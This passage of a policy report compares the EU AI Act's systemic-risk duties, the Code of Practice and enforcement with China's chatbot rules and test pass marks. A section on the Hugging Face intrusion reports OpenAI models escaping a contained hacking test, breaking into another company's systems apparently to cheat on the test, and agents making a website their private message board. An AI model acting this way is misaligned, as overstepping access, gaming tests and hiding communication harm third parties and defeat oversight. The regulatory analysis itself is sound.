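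The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as the model's size and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

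Public bodies therefore control which models the rules cover, although the compute threshold is a poor measure of danger. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice under the Act assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

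Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
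- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties specifies a weapon, a test or a level of risk. Legislators imposed the duties on systemic risk themselves but left most of the content to the Code. The same legislature was far more exact about a present harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, specifies which parts of the body count and how realistic the image must be. It also gives examples of technical safeguards that developers could use.

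### The people who drafted the Code

The AI Office chose chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Nine of them led the three groups on safety and security. The chairs of these three groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

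An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, but these figures don't show whose comments changed the text. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and the Parliament, and held separate workshops for developers. They named industry best practice and developers' experience among their sources. The third draft contained 16 commitments for developers of systemic-risk models, and the final version has 10. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

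Developers had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could write common rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 had no comparable fallback.

The choice of outside experts fits the view that governments lack the knowledge to write such rules. In their closing statement, the chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. But the outcome counts against the view that only developers have that knowledge. People without a financial stake in the companies wrote the chapter, and CSET (2025) judged that it sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices".

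### Four compulsory risks, and the place of fundamental rights

Every company that follows the Safety and Security chapter must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make an attack or accident much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
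- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

This list closely resembles the four risks that OpenAI tracked in its December 2023 framework. The chairs may have taken it from elsewhere, since the AI Act directed them to consider international approaches and its preamble discusses similar dangers. Even if developers did supply the categories, they did not control the list, because the chairs kept persuasion, in the form of manipulation, after OpenAI had dropped it.

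The list in the first drafts also included infringement of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved it to a second category of risks, which developers had to address only if they found them. The drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot know about, and that the companies building products on it should be responsible for applications that infringe rights. Human rights groups called the change a downgrade.

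The final version is a compromise. Besides the four compulsory risks, a developer must list others that could be systemic, and must consider examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A risk stays on this list only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, the developer could reasonably conclude that the problem is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models do the same, and take it off the list. A developer cannot remove a compulsory risk, such as biological weapons, in this way. It must also set measurable capability levels for the compulsory risks, but may use another criterion for other risks if such levels are unsuitable.

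The drafters have a point, because whether a model discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it. But a developer also doesn't know which of its users wants to build a weapon, and must still test whether the model could help build one. The chapter lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can cause systemic risk. The AI Act mentions fundamental rights and public safety in the same definition without ranking them, and the drafters of the Code added the ranking.

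The split between catastrophic risk and present harm also exists inside the Code, though it is partly a matter of timing. Developers must look for the four compulsory risks before release, while many present harms come under the chapter only after they happen, through incident reports. A developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If a chatbot led a user to suicide, its developer would probably have to report it, even if the developer had never listed suicide as a systemic risk.

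### The Code compared with developers' frameworks

Four of the chapter's measures show how much the drafters took from developers.

| Subject | Earlier developer frameworks | The Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Anthropic used AI Safety Levels, OpenAI four grades of risk, and Google DeepMind Critical Capability Levels | Developers define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin | Copied and strengthened |
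| Decision to stop | OpenAI ruled out releasing models above "medium" risk, and Anthropic promised to pause if capabilities outran precautions | Developers proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and otherwise withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary | Mostly copied |
| Theft of the model | Anthropic's level 3 called for security against criminal groups | Security must hold against at least a team comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million | Copied and made specific |
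| Independent oversight of risk | Median score of zero for an executive risk officer, according to Stelling and colleagues | The standard way to comply includes an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products | New for most developers |

Stelling and colleagues wrote after the Code came out, so their scores show what most companies' frameworks still lacked. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 to describe a senior risk role in detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on searching for unidentified risks, a gap the Code addresses by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Some companies may have such officers and tests without mentioning them, but the drafters did more here than edit existing policies.

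The drafters strengthened the practice of outside testing but left developers a way to avoid it. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for experts to try to misuse a level 3 model before release. The Code requires testing by qualified evaluators with no ties to the developer, normally in addition to testing by the developer's own staff. The developer must give these evaluators adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But a developer may go ahead without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

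A developer's decision to stop depends almost entirely on its own criteria. Anthropic has dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, but it has signed the Code and so remains committed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. CSET notes that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, though they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch. They can still revise their frameworks, but they must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

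The glossary also ties the rules to industry practice. The drafters defined "best practice" as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. A measure is "appropriate" if it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If all the leading companies lowered their standards together, a developer could argue that the lower standard was now appropriate. Stelling and colleagues saw a similar danger in frameworks that measure risk against competitors. The drafters limited the problem by requiring "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing models, and by defining the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The requirements for testing are therefore firmer than those for deciding what to do about the results.

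### Who signed

The Code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that it had 26 signatories at the launch on 1 August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers are not on the list, but that does not mean they refused. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline for signing. Companies without systemic-risk models can leave out the safety chapter, so the list overstates how many companies that chapter affects.

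Some objections to the Code had little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and said that parts of the Act and Code would badly damage innovation, but acknowledged that a portion promoted safety, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It accepted the safety chapter, which was the closest to what American developers had already written for themselves, and rejected the two chapters that were not about catastrophic risk. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the safety chapter partly ratified existing practice.

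Mistral's signature suggests that a statute can achieve what the company's unkept Seoul pledge did not. Gilbert + Tobin report that shortly before the Code appeared, Mistral joined 45 other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the EU's AI rules. Mistral still signed the Code. It had not published a framework as of June 2026, but the Code does not always require publication. Developers give the full document to the AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires publication, so outsiders may learn more about a developer's safeguards under its law than under the Code.

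Signatories also have some influence over how officials apply the Code. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a group to coordinate on guidance and technical developments. The AI Office chairs the group, which first met in January 2026. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has no seat as a signatory.

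### The Code's legal force

A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. This is weaker than a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following a standard obeys the law. Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, although CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offered it. The preamble to the 2026 regulation confirms the Code's weaker status by describing codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The Commission could therefore consider a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company followed every measure in the Code.

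Signing still has practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that stay out, such as Meta, must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that they have other adequate means of doing so.

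Until 2026 the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", which would have brought a voluntary text closer to general law. The EU's legislators removed this power in July 2026, reasoning that a code with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules to replace a code that the AI Office finds inadequate.

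### Author or ratifier

There is a good case that the EU ratified safeguards that developers had invented. Capability levels, precautions tied to each level and a commitment not to proceed appeared in company policies before the Code. Developers also took part in drafting the Code, their accepted practice helps define what is appropriate, and each sets its own limit on risk. Coglianese and Lazer call this kind of regulation "management-based".

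There is also a case that the EU did more than endorse what companies already did. Previously, developers had no legal duty to assess these risks, no regulator to report to and, in most cases, no independent risk officer. The Code gave them a list of risks they could not shorten and defined the attacker they had to protect against. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found that only the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. If the EU had merely endorsed existing practice, other governments could easily have done the same, but none of the other nineteen had.

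European rules may now be shaping American frameworks in turn. CSET argues that a developer is unlikely to train separate models for different markets because of the cost, so safeguards built into a model for Europe would apply everywhere. Schwab and colleagues also report a counterargument, that a company can sell the same model worldwide and prepare the extra risk assessments and disclosures only for Europe. Both arguments can be right, but about different measures. Security against theft protects every copy of a model, while a report to the AI Office protects people outside the EU only if writing it changes what the developer does.

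Neither case describes the whole arrangement, because different people made different decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which models have systemic-risk duties | Legislators, with power for the Commission to add models and move the threshold |
| Which risks every signatory must assess | The independent chairs |
| How to assess and reduce them | The chairs, drawing heavily on developers' practice |
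| How much risk is acceptable | Each developer |
| Whether the developer's answer satisfies the law | The Commission |

None of the three explanations fully fits this pattern. If the split came only from American law and politics, European officials should have chosen the thresholds for dangerous capabilities themselves, but they did not. The expertise explanation is right about those thresholds, but it does not predict that Parliament would vote for a duty before developers had published their frameworks, or that outsiders would write the Code. The inherited-mandate explanation correctly predicts that the EU would need a new body, the AI Office, but does little to explain why that body handed the drafting to independent experts.

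Who wrote the rules depends mostly on who decides what risk is acceptable, because the other rules exist to inform that decision. A developer must justify its limits to the AI Office, but it can put the model on sale without the office's approval. Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation would have required that approval. The Commission can still object afterwards, because it has exclusive power to enforce Article 55 and following the Code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the article. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their start date of 2 August 2026. Developers write their own limits, as they do in California, and the EU will become a co-author of a limit only if the AI Office uses those powers to reject a developer's version and insist on a stricter one.

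## Which half of the EU AI Act is in force and who enforces it

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but in July the EU postponed them by sixteen months. High-risk is the Act's term for AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. OpenAI therefore already has a legal duty to look for catastrophic risks in its models, while a company that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to examine its data for bias under the Act until December 2027.

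### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

| Applies from | Rules | Kind of harm | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Present | National authorities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties on systemic risk | Both | AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
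| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Present | National authorities |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Present | National authorities |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas | Mostly present | National authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as surgical robots | Mostly present | National authorities |

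According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the first eight bans also cover predicting whether someone will commit a crime and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of the bans began only in August 2026, a year and a half after they took effect. Developers of general-purpose models also had a year before their rules were enforced, and those with models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

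The transparency duties differ for companies that make AI systems and companies that use them. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) gives the examples of an image generator's maker, which must put a machine-readable mark in the generator's output, and a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions, which must put up a notice. Makers of systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

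The ban on "nudification" apps also took effect that day (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). Legislators added it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the same July amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, and gave companies about four months to prepare. They could evidently move fast on a present harm, but a ban is simpler to impose because it requires no technical standard.

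The high-risk duties are more extensive. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, will have to manage its risks, examine its data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some organisations that use such tools must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The Commission is taking comments on a draft form for that assessment until 15 January 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

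### Who wanted the delay

The 46 European companies that asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 had political support. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, had called for a pause the month before. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 competitiveness report had shaped the Commission's agenda, urged the Commission to delay the high-risk rules in particular.

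The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that companies could not reasonably comply with duties whose technical standards did not exist. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. Many member states were also late in appointing authorities. The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council turned those into fixed dates.

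More than a hundred civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package of digital amendments as a rollback of rights. In their view, people treated unfairly by software are suffering because officials are late. The high-risk duties generally do not cover systems already on the market when the duties start to apply, unless the maker significantly changes the design, so sixteen more months of sales will leave more systems exempt even after the delay ends.

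The Commission's reason was real but probably not the only one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that attributes the slow implementation partly to fears about competitiveness. Neither reason held back the duties on models. Their developers could follow the Code of Practice instead of waiting for standards. They were also few and mostly American, whereas the high-risk duties fall on a great many European banks, employers and manufacturers. It is hard to say which reason mattered more, but neither concerns which harms are worse.

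### Who enforces what

Only the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, supervise most high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor does so when the EU's own institutions use them.

The 2026 amendment moved part of this national work to Brussels. The AI Office now also supervises an AI system if the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine that the Commission already regulates. National authorities still supervise such systems in some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions. ChatGPT meets both tests because OpenAI provides both the model and the product, and the Commission has designated the product a very large search engine.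 If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a small firm bought access to the model and built the tool itself.

The AI Office has four main powers over models, which Gao sets out article by article. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. These orders can include restricting a model, withdrawing it or recalling it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

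The staff is small for powers of this size. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and the New York Times later reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. The chairs who drafted the Code had recommended 100. National preparations were further behind. According to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. A country may have a working authority but not have sent the notice, and more countries have probably sent it since March. Still, the figure somewhat supports the Commission's argument that the member states were not ready.

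### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the letters show that the office now expects companies to have finished preparing.

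Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office wanted to know:

- how developers keep people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
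- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests. The Commission sent the safety questions to fewer developers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission sends a second one and can fine the company for ignoring that too.

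In October Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The three topics Virkkunen listed match those in the August letters, so she may have been referring to the same requests. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed as a result, and whether new models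 were becoming harder to monitor.

Three months after the first letters, the AI Office was still collecting information. An open letter from several research and advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament urged it to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as computing power and test results. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The office has not yet shown that it can overrule a developer's own judgement of risk, though three months is not long for a regulator with 40 specialists.

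### What the Hugging Face intrusion revealed

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face was the victim of a mild form of loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess.

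Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It told law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. It did not know whose agent it was, but DW reports that its co-founder later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI came forward five days after the announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

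Accounts differ on when the EU learned of the hack. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. But OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, and *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, though that timing rests on one news report. In both accounts, the regulator got its information from the developer. Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, notes that nearly everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI.

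In a second case, outside security researchers said publicly in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed it had received no formal incident report. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board for themselves. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, and OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly.

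Lawyers also disagree on whether the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, points out that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty. Digital SME replies that one of the two models was on sale in Europe, so its developer already had to secure it and report incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) agree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The Commission interprets the duties on systemic risk most broadly, as applying from the start of a model's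 main training until its retirement.

If the Commission is wrong, the gap is serious. A developer's most capable model is usually unreleased, and OpenAI could have run the same test with unreleased models alone. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment something goes on the market. That suits hiring software, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but a model that breaks out during testing can do damage before there is any product. Recall is also a weak remedy for such a model, because a developer can say it has shut the model down and is using another, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out in the same article.

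### Present harms under older law

Laws that predate the Act already give people in the EU some protection from biased or harmful AI. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to credit scoring. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit scoring is also on the Act's high-risk list, but the Act's duties for it will not apply until four years after the ruling.

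National regulators have used the same law against chatbots. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the danger to children. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for lacking a legal basis for the processing and an effective age check. The 2023 order came before the Act existed, and the authority's mandate doesn't mention AI companions. Data protection law covers only the handling of personal data, so a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice without breaking data rules would fall under other laws.

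The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is one of these. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest services, and in January 2026 opened an investigation of X over sexual images that users made with its chatbot Grok. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so it can require OpenAI to assess risks to elections, children and fundamental rights. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, who sees the platform law as the main framework for harms from how people use ChatGPT. She thinks the EU still needs the AI Act to govern how companies train models, which the platform law does not cover, and recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams link their risk assessments.

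A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective chatbot, including those who suffer medically recognised psychological harm, will be able to claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Gori notes that a manufacturer may argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and asks whether that should be enough when the product is an AI system, or whether somebody should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

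### Brussels and the national capitals

Public bodies in the EU have made both catastrophic-risk and present-harm safeguards obligatory, whereas Congress has passed no general AI law requiring either. The EU still splits the two kinds of safeguard, but between levels of government. An office in Brussels enforces the rules on catastrophic risk, and 27 sets of national authorities will enforce most of the Act's rules on present harm once these apply. This division fits the Act better than EU law as a whole, because the Commission also polices the largest platforms, and the 2026 amendment took supervision of products such as ChatGPT away from national authorities. Who supervises a company now depends about as much on its size and its control of the model as on the kind of harm.

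Private parties do much of the testing for both catastrophic risks and present harms. Developers evaluate their own models, with outside help under the Code, and most makers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance before selling them. The AI Office can legally demand access to a model, a power no American agency had when the first frameworks appeared, but it can't ask about an escape if it doesn't know one happened.

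This evidence favours the part of the expertise explanation that concerns access. The inherited-mandate explanation fits the evidence on present harms, since a court and a data protection authority acted years before the Act's high-risk duties. It also correctly predicted that enforcement on catastrophic risk would begin later than those actions. But it would not have predicted that, within the Act itself, the new office would be at work before the established national authorities had high-risk duties to enforce.

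## China's binding rules on content and chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, has had binding rules on AI in force since March 2022, more than two years before the EU's AI Act. China has no general AI law. Instead, the CAC and other ministries have issued separate rules for each new kind of product, and a standards committee has turned the vaguer duties into tests with pass marks.

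### The rules in order

| In force from | Rules on | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | File influential algorithms with the regulator, let users switch off personalisation, avoid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people | Label content, verify users' identities, file algorithms |
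| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Keep training data and output lawful, uphold "Core Socialist Values", handle complaints |
| 1 September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Label content in the form that a national standard sets |
| 15 July 2026 | Human-like interaction, such as AI companions | Assess safety before launch, protect minors, avoid inducing dependence, step in when a user is in danger |

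Xie, Ren and Zhou's overview from the law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), describes the resulting system as largely complete. The rules are cumulative. A company offering an AI companion must still file its algorithms, label its output and check its training data under the older rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

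For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, China has mostly issued guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two economic ministries published guidelines in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour as reasons for the guidelines. It also cites a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. A national standard on connecting and identifying agents followed in June, as Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post.

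The industry ministry went further in November for phones, tablets and wearables with a pre-installed agent. It is extending the testing that telecoms devices already undergo before they can connect to the network, so that it also covers agents. Zhou (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that manufacturers must also have experts assess a plan before they add an agent to devices already in use.

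Other measures are still drafts or plans. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of its basic regulation on internet services, which dates from 2000. CCTV News reported that the revision would require safety assessments of services able to sway public opinion and let regulators ban serious offenders from the industry. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

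### From a rule to a test

A company must file a generative AI service if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) records the completed filing. If the company only calls a model that somebody else has already filed, it registers the product locally instead. Either way, it must display the model's name and the filing or registration number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered ones by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings have risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The totals count only successful applications, so they don't show how many companies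 fail or give up.

The 2023 rules told companies to uphold Core Socialist Values but gave them no way to measure whether a chatbot did so. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) explains that TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, provided a way to test this some months later. A revised version became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November. As a recommended standard, it is not binding by itself, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, and regulators can use it as a reference.

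CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, lists the 31 risks that a company must test for. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions on these risks, another of at least 500 that the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 that it should answer. It must update all three every month.

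| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
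| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer its own chatbot to the public. It first checks a possible source of training data, sampling 400 pages from one website, and finds illegal or "unhealthy" content on 26 of them, or 6.5 per cent. The limit is 5 per cent, so it can't use the site. It trains the model on other sources and asks it 1,000 questions from the main bank. The company's staff find 70 unacceptable answers, a pass rate of 93 per cent, but its software finds 110, a pass rate of 89 per cent. Both rates must reach 90 per cent, so the model fails.

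The company can't solve this by adding a filter, because the test applies to the model's raw output. The company instead trains the model to be more careful, and the software now finds only 60 bad answers. The model also refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, five more than required. But it has become so cautious that it refuses 27 of the 300 it should answer, above the limit of 15. The model passes every test only after another round of training, and the company can then submit its assessment.

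The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid politics altogether. The chatbot's answers must also be acceptable when these subjects come up in the main test.

Unlike most American present-harm safeguards, this test applies at the model layer, before anyone uses the product. Like New York's and the EU's rules, it leaves most of the testing to private parties, but it sets numerical pass marks. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

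### What the rules protect people from

The rules on political content are the most detailed. Every company must keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It must update the library every week.

Discrimination has a narrower meaning in these rules than in New York's or Colorado's. The standard tests whether a chatbot produces discriminatory content, for example about women or people from a particular region, but doesn't measure whether hiring software selects fewer women than men. The 2022 rules do regulate one kind of discriminatory decision, charging customers different prices based on the data an algorithm has about them.

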